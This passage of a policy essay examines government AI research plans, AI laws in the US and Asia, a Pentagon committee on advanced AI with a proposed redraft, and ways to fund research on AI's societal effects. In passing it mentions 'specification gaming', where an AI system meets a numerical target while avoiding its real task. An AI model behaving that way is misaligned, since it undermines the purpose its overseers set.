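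The government asked for comments before the next update. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, urged officials in its *RFI Response* (2022) to make safety research "forward-looking", because methods that work on today's systems may fail on more capable ones. It also wanted research on how to govern AI to draw on detailed knowledge of the technology.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), issued under the Biden administration, addresses long-term effects more directly than any other plan in the American series. It lists existential risk from artificial general intelligence, large social or environmental problems that could arise as AI becomes entangled with daily life, and "specification gaming", in which a system meets a numerical target while avoiding the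 task it was supposed to do. It also calls for large-scale research on how AI and society influence each other, including AI's effects on workplaces, patients' experience of health care and the way students learn.

All of this is close to what a long-term research mandate should contain. But none of the proposed measures of progress counts research on safety or social effects. The measures include total investment in AI research, scholarships, programmes involving several agencies, and the users and datasets of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data. Agencies could therefore have done well on every measure while ignoring the passage on long-term risks.

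The shared resource has since grown, and has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Measurement alone does not explain this growth, because the resource also had strong support from universities and companies. But three years later, the public can see how many teams received computing power, and would have much more trouble finding out how many studied the effects of AI on patients or pupils.

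President Trump's second administration took a different approach in its July 2025 action plan, which is about "winning the AI race", according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) promises a new national research plan, led by the White House science office. The American Institute of Physics reported that the action plan hinted at priorities for the research plan, including "theoretical, computational, and experimental" research.

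The action plan also recommended that the Department of Labor set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to evaluate AI's effect on workers and publish recurring analyses. This commitment is much closer to the subject of long-term effects, and it is better than most because it names a department and calls for repeated results.

The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the remaining 33. The Center credits the Department of Labor with guidance on AI literacy, an apprenticeship website and about $50 million in retraining grants, but mentions neither the research hub nor a new national research plan. Either may have advanced without appearing in a short article,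 but if the administration wanted credit for that progress, it would presumably have made it easy to find.

The reviewers also noticed that departments had a better record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document than on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreement with others. A long-term study falls into the second, harder group.

Testing of advanced models has done better. In 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published evaluations of several Chinese models, including a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities conducted with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center says no public record yet shows how agencies use such findings.

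### China's plans and Singapore's

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan is famous for aiming to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. It also directs officials to assess risks, keep the technology safe and controllable, and pay attention to employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. This was an unusually early attempt to separate short-term effects from long-term ones, but the passage does not assign any agency to measure them or set a date for findings.

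The government was more specific about rules. It wanted a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment capabilities by 2025, and has introduced measures including ethical norms in 2021 and binding rules on generative AI in 2023.

China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy also calls for stronger assessment of the risks to employment, but sets no deadline. Eight years after its first plan, the Chinese government had dated targets for AI use but still none for research on how that use affects workers. Canada's 2026 strategy has the same imbalance.

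Some of China's later work on safety is international or voluntary. The World Internet Conference cites the agreement, signed in Shanghai in July 2026, to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a safety commitment that an industry alliance organised for Chinese companies. Neither makes a ministry responsible for studying Chinese users over time.

Singapore, with about six million people, shows what a smaller state can do with a strategy. In its second national AI strategy, published in December 2023, the government set a measurable goal of increasing the number of AI specialists to 15,000. In 2024 it made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. The following year it brought together researchers from several countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and published the result as the Singapore Consensus.

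Organising a research agenda was a sensible choice for a small country, since it costs far less than carrying out the research. The consensus mainly covers technical questions, such as how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release, and other states can use the answers. Singapore's own schools and employers will need different studies, which the consensus does not commit anyone to fund.

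### Grading a promise

The difference between a strong promise and a weak one is often visible in a single sentence. A reader can grade any passage by giving it one point for each of five features:

- **Named actor.** The passage identifies a body that has to answer if nothing happens. "The government" is too broad.
- **Firm verb.** On a given day, an outsider could say whether the body has done the thing. "Publish" and "establish" pass, while "support", "explore" and "coordinate" fail.
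- **Money.** There is a sum, or a share of a named budget.
- **Date.** There is a deadline or a fixed interval.
- **Public output.** The work ends in something that people outside government can read or use.

Information from elsewhere in the same document can count if it clearly applies to the passage. The table shows how the test applies to four phrases.

| Phrase | Actor | Verb | Money | Date | Output | Score |
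|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021: establish "medium and long term horizon scanning functions" | No | Yes | No | Yes, six months | No | 2 |
| US, 2023: long-term risks "need additional research" | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| US, 2025: "publishing a new National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan" | Yes, the White House science office | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Canada, 2026: "track and assess the societal, labour market, and economic impacts of AI" | Yes, Statistics Canada | No | No | No | No | 1 |

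Some of these marks are debatable. The Office for AI was responsible for delivering the whole British strategy, so a generous reader might give the first phrase a point for its actor. "Track" is also a borderline verb. Two people should therefore grade each passage separately and compare their marks. If the strategy is a translation, at least one of them should read the original, because a translator can easily turn "should" into "will".

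A score measures how easily outsiders can check a promise, not how much the promise matters. The 2025 phrase scores highest of the four, yet the administration could keep that promise with a research plan that never mentions long-term effects. The American passage from 2023 covers the right problems but scores zero. A reader should therefore check whether a passage concerns the effects of prolonged use, slow changes in society or future systems before grading it.

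The score also does not predict what a government will do. The British commitment to work with researchers on catastrophic risks would score at most one point, yet the government went on to set up a major institute. This depended on events and on ministers who took an interest. If they had lost interest, nobody could have shown that they had broken a promise.

Ministers could have raised the Canadian phrase from one point to five without making it much longer. For example, they could have written that Statistics Canada will survey the same 8,000 workers every year, at a cost of $6 million a year, and publish the first results by 30 June 2028. A journalist could then check on 1 July 2028 whether the results were out and, if they weren't, would know which agency to ask.

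## Writing the duty into law

A legislature can put a promise in a statute so that it outlasts the ministers who made it. Officials will then do roughly what the statute requires, but where it is vague they will usually do what suits them. A clause that orders research on the effects of AI has eight parts.

| Part | What the text has to settle | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Which office answers for the work | "The state" |
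| Task | A piece of work that somebody can finish | "Promote research" |
| Deadline | A date or a fixed interval | "In due course" |
| Money and staff | Where both will come from | "Within existing resources" |
| Access to data | Who must hand over which records, and how fast | Nothing at all |
| Publication | What the public gets, when, and with which exceptions | "Selected analysis" |
| Reply | Who must answer the findings in writing | "Take into consideration" |
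| Review or end | When the legislature looks at the duty again | An end date that falls before the results |

Access to data needs a law more than the other parts of the duty do, because without one an AI company can refuse a minister's request for its usage records. The end date also deserves more thought than it usually gets, because a legislature that closes a programme after five years wastes much of the money it spent on a ten-year study.

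### Five laws compared

AI laws took effect in China on 1 January 2026, in Taiwan on 14 January and in South Korea on 22 January. Japan's AI promotion act had been fully in force since September 2025. Congress enacted the American law, the oldest of the five, on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, has the text under *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

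| Law | Who acts | Duty closest to studying AI's effects | Timing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National AI Initiative Act | The National Science Foundation | Commission a study of AI's impact on the workforce | Contract within 90 days, report within two years | A yearly funding estimate for the wider initiative |
| Japan, AI promotion act | The state, with a headquarters under the prime minister | Analyse cases in which misuse of AI infringed people's rights | No date for the research | "Necessary" fiscal measures |
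| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | The state | Strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks | None | None |
| Taiwan, AI Basic Act | The government, with a committee under the premier | Promote AI research and development | Two years to bring existing laws into line | As much as public finances allow |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The Minister of Science and ICT | Plan for the changes AI brings to education, work, the economy and culture | A new plan every three years | The state is to seek stable funding |

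China's legislators added Article 20 in October 2025, putting both halves of the mandate in one sentence. Under the article, the state supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, improves ethical rules, strengthens risk monitoring, and promotes the use and "healthy development" of AI. The article does not require any ministry to carry out these tasks or set a deadline for them. Its main use is probably that ministries can cite it when they ask for money or write detailed rules.

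Japan's act comes closer to a research duty. Under Article 16, the state is to follow developments in AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper use infringed people's rights, and advise companies and research bodies based on what it learns. This work is useful, but it begins with harm that somebody has already noticed, and a slow decline in children's writing would produce no case to analyse.

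In South Korea, the minister's three-year plan must cover how AI is changing society, and the minister must compile and publish surveys and statistics on AI. Each new plan gives researchers a chance to ask for better measurements. However, the minister can base the chapter on education entirely on predictions, without testing any pupils. The same act, as passed, says the minister "may" run an AI safety institute, so closing the institute would not breach the act.

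### "Shall", "shall promote" and "within available means"

The American act uses the same verb for very different duties. Section 5105 says that the National Science Foundation "shall enter into a contract" with the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, within 90 days. The Academies had to study the current and future impact of AI on American workers, report to Congress within two years of the act and put the report on a public website. An outsider could check whether each step had happened.

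In section 5101, the president "shall" carry out activities that include "sustained and consistent support" for AI research. Funding ten projects or a thousand would count as supporting research. The terms "shall promote" and "shall support" set a direction but no minimum, so it is very hard to show that officials have breached such a duty. The phrase "as appropriate", which appears many times in the act, gives them even more discretion.

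The firm clause produced the required report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which the National Academies published in November 2024, almost two years after the deadline of 1 January 2023. Congress had ordered only one report, so the Academies had no duty to study the same questions again once AI agents came into wide use. Section 5105 also required the study to identify the data needed to track AI's effects on workers, but did not require any agency to collect that data.

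Limiting a duty to what the state can afford also weakens it. Under Taiwan's act, the government should budget generously for AI within its fiscal capacity. This qualification is realistic, since no legislature can promise money the state does not have. But the government decides what it can afford, so in a bad year it can meet the duty by spending almost nothing. A drafter can reduce this risk by setting a small minimum that applies every year, such as repeating one survey, and applying the qualification only to the rest. Alternatively, the law could require the finance minister to publish the reasons whenever the state spends less than planned.

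English translations can hide some of these differences. Japanese drafters use *shinakereba naranai* for a strict "must" and *mono to suru* for a milder form, often for the state's own tasks. Translators commonly render both as "shall". Article 16 of the Japanese act uses the milder form. China's Article 20 uses the plain present ("the state supports"), while the same law uses the Chinese equivalent of "shall" for the duties of network operators.

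### A required measure that nobody supplied

The American act has a second research duty, and what happened to it shows why a clause needs to require a written reply. Section 5103 requires a committee of federal agencies to produce a strategic plan and update it at least every three years. The plan must set "goals, priorities, and metrics" for, among other things, how agencies support research on ethical, legal, environmental, safety and other societal issues.

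The Biden administration's research plan of May 2023 has no measure of progress that counts such research, so it seems to fall short of what Congress ordered. Congress also created an advisory committee that could point this out, with members from universities, companies and civil society. The committee must report at least every three years, including on whether the initiative deals adequately with ethical, safety and societal issues. But the agencies only have to "take into consideration" its recommendations.

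If the 2023 document counts as the plan that the act requires, its three-year update was due by May 2026. The Wilson Center's August 2026 review mentions no new plan.

Congress was more careful about information on money. AGORA's copy shows that the White House science office must send Congress a yearly estimate of the funds needed, and the agencies must report their spending within 90 days of each presidential budget request. These sections produce good information about spending, but the money still depends on an appropriation. The initiative ends ten years after enactment, on 1 January 2031, so a ten-year study that begins in 2028 would need a new legal basis within three years.

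### Section 1535, a committee on advanced AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the American military. Congress passes one every year, which makes it a convenient place to put AI provisions that might fail as separate bills. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen of them, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. One is short enough to examine in full; its text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

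Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its joint chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Another 11 officials are members because of their posts: the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the chief financial officer, and the chief digital and AI officer. The Secretary fills the remaining seats from the military departments, centres for defence innovation and other parts of the department.

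The members are very senior, so they could act on what they learn. But the list leaves out the under secretary for personnel, who is responsible for training and for the people who will work with these systems. It also leaves out the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons and other equipment work. The Secretary may add both but does not have to.

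The committee has six tasks:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting, governing and reducing the risks of AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence.
2. Analyse where the technology is heading over several time horizons, including AI agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure that future systems would need.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing artificial general intelligence.
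4. Analyse how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect operations and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ethical and technical limits, ways for humans to override a system, an estimate of resources and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

Most of this concerns future systems. The fourth and fifth tasks also concern controlled use, because a commander who has relied on AI for years may become worse at noticing when to override it. But the committee can complete both tasks by writing an analysis, without testing any commanders.

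It must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027, in unclassified form with an optional classified annex, and must publish the unclassified part. All the section's requirements end on 31 December 2027.

### The gaps in the section

Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could push the Pentagon to prepare for advanced AI, but they see several ways it could fail. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so it has to draw on existing resources. It has few required steps and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members may hand the work to subordinates with less authority, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves difficult disagreements for later. After the report, the committee will exist for another 11 months with nothing specific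 to deliver.

The wording has other weaknesses. Congress defined "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not "artificial general intelligence", the term on which much of the work depends. It is also unclear when a system counts as more advanced than any existing one. A model that would have qualified in December 2025 may be in ordinary use by the time of the report. The Deputy Secretary has no deadline for publishing the unclassified part, and nobody has to reply to the findings. The section also gives the committee no right to information from AI companies, although they hold much of what it needs to know about future models.

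As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Secretary had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether it had met. They point out that the department was not required to announce either, so the lack of an announcement did not prove neglect. There still seems to be no public confirmation in early December, less than two months before the report is due.

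On 3 March, before the deadline for creating the committee, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), suggests that the committee study how to detect secret AI development in China and whether AI systems could rapidly speed up AI research. These are good questions, but all six suggested areas concern China or competition with it. If Congress supervises a broad mandate mainly through one interested senator, the committee may well concentrate on that senator's subject. A staff briefing, if Banks got one, would also leave no public record.

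Congress wrote better notice rules elsewhere in the same act. Under section 1533, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones, starting with the team's creation. Under section 1061, the department must notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected length. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that regular briefings like those in section 1533 would have helped the steering committee.

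Section 1533 also illustrates the importance of definitions. The department must assess "major" AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. The limit keeps the work manageable, but as the commentary notes, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. (Section 1534, on test environments for AI, belongs with the later discussion of controlled use.)

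### A redraft

Congress could fix section 1535 by amending it in a later defence act. The version below keeps the six tasks and the January report. The numbers are illustrative, and a real drafter would check them with the department.

1. **Notice.** Within 30 days of this amendment, the Secretary shall publish the date on which the Secretary established the Committee, the names of its members and the dates of its meetings. If the Secretary has not established it, the Secretary shall do so within the same 30 days.
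2. **Members.** The Committee shall also include the Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and three scientists from outside the Department who have no financial interest in a company that sells AI to it.
3. **Attendance.** A member may send a deputy to no more than one meeting a year. The Committee shall publish attendance with each report.
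4. **Staff and money.** The Secretary shall assign at least ten full-time staff to the Committee and shall make $6 million a year available for its work from funds appropriated to the Department.
5. **Information.** Each part of the Department shall give the Committee any test result, incident report or usage record within 30 days of a request. Every new contract for an advanced AI system shall place the same duty on the supplier.
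6. **Long-term study.** By 30 September 2027, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation shall begin a study that tests the same 600 officers and analysts every year for eight years, including their ability to notice and override errors by AI systems. This duty continues after the Committee ends.
7. **Reports.** After the first report, the Deputy Secretary shall submit an update by 31 January each year. The Deputy Secretary shall publish the unclassified part of every report within 14 days and name the general subjects of anything withheld, unless naming a subject would itself reveal classified information.
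8. **Reply.** Within 90 days of each report, the Secretary shall publish an answer to every unclassified recommendation, stating what the Department will do and by when, or why it will not act. The Secretary shall answer classified recommendations in writing to the congressional defence committees.
9. **Definitions.** The Committee shall publish the tests by which it decides that a system is "advanced" or approaches "artificial general intelligence", and shall review them every year.
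10. **Review and end.** By 30 June 2030, the Comptroller General shall advise Congress whether to renew the Committee. It ends on 31 December 2030 unless Congress renews it.

The sixth item changes the section most. The existing committee will expire before any study of prolonged use could produce results, so the redraft gives the study to a permanent office. The committee's new end date is the same as that of the team under section 1533, so the committee would be able to use several years of that team's assessments.

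Some of these repairs have drawbacks. Outside scientists would need security clearances, which can take months. Suppliers may charge more if they have to share usage records, or may refuse to sell. The fourth item still depends on Congress appropriating money to the department, and a later Congress could forbid spending it this way. The next section discusses how to set such a sum and whether to fix a spending floor. The attendance rule only embarrasses members who stay away, but deputy heads of the armed services probably care whether Congress sees their names on a list of absentees.

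A simpler clause might also be easier to pass. The members of Congress who wrote section 1535 may have left out money and staff because a committee that costs nothing attracts few opponents. If legislators have to choose, the notice, the publication deadline and the written reply are the best parts to keep, since they cost almost nothing. No wording can make members of Congress take an interest, but Basumallik and colleagues are probably right that sustained attention from even a few would help.

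### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump used a much quicker method on 4 October 2026, when he named four officials in a social media post to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", his preferred term for artificial intelligence being "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The other members named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff, and will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others.

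Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority or budget. It is supposed to build on the companies' safety accord, a single page with no penalties or timeline. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon declined.

The Force nevertheless held its first official meeting on 15 October, 11 days after the announcement. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). A president who wants quick action can clearly convene officials faster than Congress can. The Pentagon had more than three months to create the section 1535 committee, and nearly three months after that period ended there was no public sign that it had done so.

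According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Force is due to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. At its first meeting, it also agreed to commission a risk report from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". Counting from 15 October, the Force's own report is due by 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the section 1535 report.

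Neither employment nor education is among the three areas. Assessing AI's effect on jobs would therefore need a separate instruction, as would studying how prolonged use affects people. Four months would also be too short to measure these effects, but the advisers could use the time to list the measurements agencies should begin.

The February and January reports will also have very different legal positions. If the Pentagon misses its date, it breaks a law, and the defence committees can demand an explanation. An executive order created the Force, so the White House can postpone its report, keep it private or drop it without breaching a founding statute. The science advisers offer little extra protection, because their council was also created by an executive order, number 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). A later president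 could dissolve both the Force and the council.

The Force still has some power, because its leaders keep the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's agency, for example, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Companies therefore had reason to listen when the Force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael is to build a system through which laboratories give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. This system could produce valuable data, but researchers need the same records year after year. Unless Congress requires companies to keep reporting, the records may stop when the president loses interest.

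### The bills before Congress

Congress could give a public body such a right to information. As of early December 2026, its members had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the news outlet Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

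Federal proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

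Evaluators inside the companies would solve the problem of access better than anything in section 1535, at least for research on future systems, because they could see test results and incidents that a company might not otherwise share. To study slower effects, a regulator would instead need records of how people use a model in the years after its release, in a form that researchers can link to school or employment data without identifying anyone.

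A drafter could add this duty to any of the three bills in a few lines. The new regulator would collect a fixed set of anonymised usage statistics from large developers every year, give approved researchers access to them, and publish a report every two years on AI's effects on work, education and health. The Commerce Secretary would have to answer each report in writing. Developers would object to the cost and the risk to users' privacy. The privacy objection is serious enough that the bill should specify who may see the data and the penalties for misuse. Whether a court could force the regulator to do this work depends on who has the right to sue.

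## Deciding how much to spend

The $6 million a year in the redraft of section 1535 was an illustration. A legislature has to decide how much to spend and how easily a later government can cut the funding.

### Four ways to fix the sum

The simplest method is to decide the amount every year. Legislators can then move money to whatever seems most urgent and soon stop funding a poor study, but good studies are just as exposed to cuts. For fiscal 2026, the US president asked for $27.9 billion for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and Congress enacted $47.5 billion, according to Hutter (2026), in *Director's Update*. The same request would have cut the National Science Foundation by 56.9 percent and the Institute of Education Sciences, which funds research on schools, by 67.1 percent, according to COSSA (2025), an association of social science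 organisations. Congress protected the NIH that time, but a team that follows pupils for ten years needs its funding approved ten times, and it cannot go back to measure the pupils in a year it missed.

A multi-year grant protects a study from one bad budget. Britain's Treasury allocated £2 billion for AI over the four years from 2026–27, Highways Magazine reports, although the listed uses are mostly computing power, university courses and adoption in public services. But money promised to old projects is not available for new ones, and the shortage is worst when an agency has to pay each grant in full at the start. Suppose an agency spends 100 million a year on a hundred five-year grants, each worth 1 million a year. Every year twenty grants end, which frees 20 million for twenty new ones. If the agency has to switch to paying for all five years upfront, that 20 million funds only four new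 grants. Senator Patty Murray said a White House plan to pay NIH grants this way would have meant thousands fewer of them, according to JD Supra's *Congress Rejects Cuts, but Control of NIH Is Weak*.

A spending floor reserves a minimum share of a larger budget for research on effects. It keeps a ministry from spending everything on promotion, but it doesn't protect the larger budget from cuts. The US genome institute received $663.2 million for 2026, and the president has requested $620 million for 2027. If Congress agrees and the institute spreads the cut evenly, the money under its 5 percent floor will also fall by about 6.5 percent.

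A levy on developers raises money without competing with hospitals for tax revenue. For example, a charge of 0.1 percent on 20 billion of domestic AI revenue would raise 20 million a year. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. But a levy raises less when the industry does badly, and companies that pay it will want a say in what researchers study. A tax on chips would also fall on the universities and hospitals that buy them.

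Spending on safety research would take some AI services away from other people or delay them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on stronger models. If safety research takes computing power from customers, they lose services now. If it takes power from work on stronger models, the services those models would provide arrive later. In Gan's main scenario, taking power from customers causes the smaller loss only if they can use more than 63.5 percent of the laboratory's computing power once the race to build stronger models is over. The figure depends on many assumptions, but a legislator can use the reasoning to ask a company what it would cut.

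Voluntary gifts are a weak substitute for a levy. Nvidia has pledged computing power worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The pledge is generous, but researchers can't use computing power to pay an interviewer to visit 5,000 families.

### The genome programme's 5 percent

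The best-known spending floor began at a press conference in October 1988, when James Watson, the first director of the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, unexpectedly announced that some of its budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. The field became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Watson's motives are still disputed. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, Boyer and McEwen ask whether he was really concerned about these effects or wanted to protect the project's funding.

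The NIH's share started at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991 (Dolan, Lee and Cho, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, 2022). The Department of Energy, the NIH's partner, added 3 percent of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore challenged an official about it at a hearing. In 1993 Congress wrote the NIH's share into law as "not less than 5 percent". The Department of Energy later closed its programme, but the NIH's has continued for more than twenty years since the genome project ended. In May 2026 staff at the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) proposed another round of grants (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research*, 2026).

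The minimum has worked as intended. The programme's funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020 and $23.53 million in 2023, the last figure from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). But the minimum has also worked much like a maximum, since the share stayed between 5.12 and 5.37 percent from 2018 to 2021. If officials treat the minimum as the normal amount, the share will stay close to what the legislature set, however much the need for research grows.

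A drafter who writes "5 percent of the budget" should also say which budget. In practice, the institute applies the 5 percent to its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers. Five percent of its whole 2026 appropriation would be about $33 million.

Some results of this funding are easy to trace. In 1991 the programme funded seven studies of carrier screening for cystic fibrosis. These studies were the basis for an NIH conference in 1997, and two medical colleges used the conference's recommendations in their guidelines for doctors. Early work on genetic discrimination contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008. Other grants changed how researchers ask for consent to reuse stored tissue. Findings from the programme also informed a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case that ended the patenting of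 natural human genes. Boyer and McEwen add that work on altering the genes of future children, which critics once dismissed as fanciful, now informs the debate about gene editing.

These accounts come from people close to the programme. Boyer and McEwen directed it, and Dolan works at a centre it funds. Many others also campaigned against genetic discrimination, so nobody can say how much later the 2008 act would have come without the research. Even by the dates in these accounts, the act took about eighteen years.

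The most common criticism is that the findings had little direct influence on policy. Grant-holders wrote papers, and nobody in government had to act on them. At first a working group of outside experts tried to fill this gap with task forces on insurance and privacy. In 1996 its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned, accusing the institute of interfering with its budget and its positions. The rest of the group resigned after an outside review found its mandate too broad for any single body and recommended a separate policy committee under the health secretary. Andrews later reported hearing Watson say the aim had been a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". A later report on NHGRI's website noted that many observers thought the programme too "siloed", which was a particular problem for policy.

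The wording of the law helps to explain this. The official text published by GovInfo describes the task as "reviewing and funding proposals" on ethical and legal issues, so an official who does that has complied even if no minister reads the results. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand that every grant change policy, and they want funders to say clearly who is responsible for passing findings on. That seems right for the researchers, but a legislature can get more from the same money by adding the written reply discussed earlier, which puts the burden on policymakers.

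### Nanotechnology and relabelled money

The American nanotechnology programme had no such floor. In 2006 federal agencies reported spending $37.7 million on research into the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, about 3 percent of their nanotechnology research spending. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the projects behind that figure and found that 22 of the 119, which received about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about those risks. Many of the 22 aimed to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards.

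By 2012, reported spending on these risks had passed $100 million, more than 5 percent of the total. A programme can therefore reach the genome programme's share without a law requiring it, at least while Congress and the press pay attention. Norway chose a middle course. Its research council spent 2 to 5 percent of its nanotechnology programme's budget on ethical, legal and social aspects, according to Dolan and colleagues.

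Relabelling is at least as easy in AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and will make it easier to sell. Gan finds that little is lost by fixing a constant share for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work, unless safety work also advances what models can do. In that case, learning how much it advances them changes which divisions of computing power are feasible.

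In its latest figures, the UK Treasury listed £415 million of spending under the heading "AI Security": £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in computer systems. Only the institute's share is mainly for research on AI itself. Most of the rest pays for using AI against other dangers, much as the nanotechnology agencies paid for pollution sensors. These projects may be excellent, but a government with a spending floor should not count them towards it.

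A law can make relabelling harder by requiring the ministry to publish every project it counts, with a one-paragraph description and the sum. Auditors can then review the projects, as the Government Accountability Office did. A simple test is whether a project's result would still be useful if it showed that the technology does harm.

### The call for a third

Many researchers think 5 percent is far too little for AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Its 25 authors include two of the most cited researchers in the field and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

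"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that making models larger will not by itself solve problems such as dishonest output or unpredictable behaviour in new situations, so somebody has to work on them directly. It cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. It also argues that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend more than 3 percent, but they don't support one-third in particular. The paper contains no calculation of what the money would buy, and a share of publications is not the same as a share of spending. The same kind of argument can support other numbers. In 1996 the sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the genome working group, called the 95-to-5 split "absurd" and asked, "What about 50:50?"

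The third is also mostly for technical work such as oversight, robustness and testing, so little of it would fund studies of prolonged use.

Companies have found it hard to stick to such shares. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on keeping superintelligent systems under control. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024.

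### Jones's model

Jones tries to calculate how much to spend, starting from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI at least that high, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones concedes that the comparison has many limitations and uses it mainly to motivate a model.

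In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives once, after about ten years. They care only about their own lives. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

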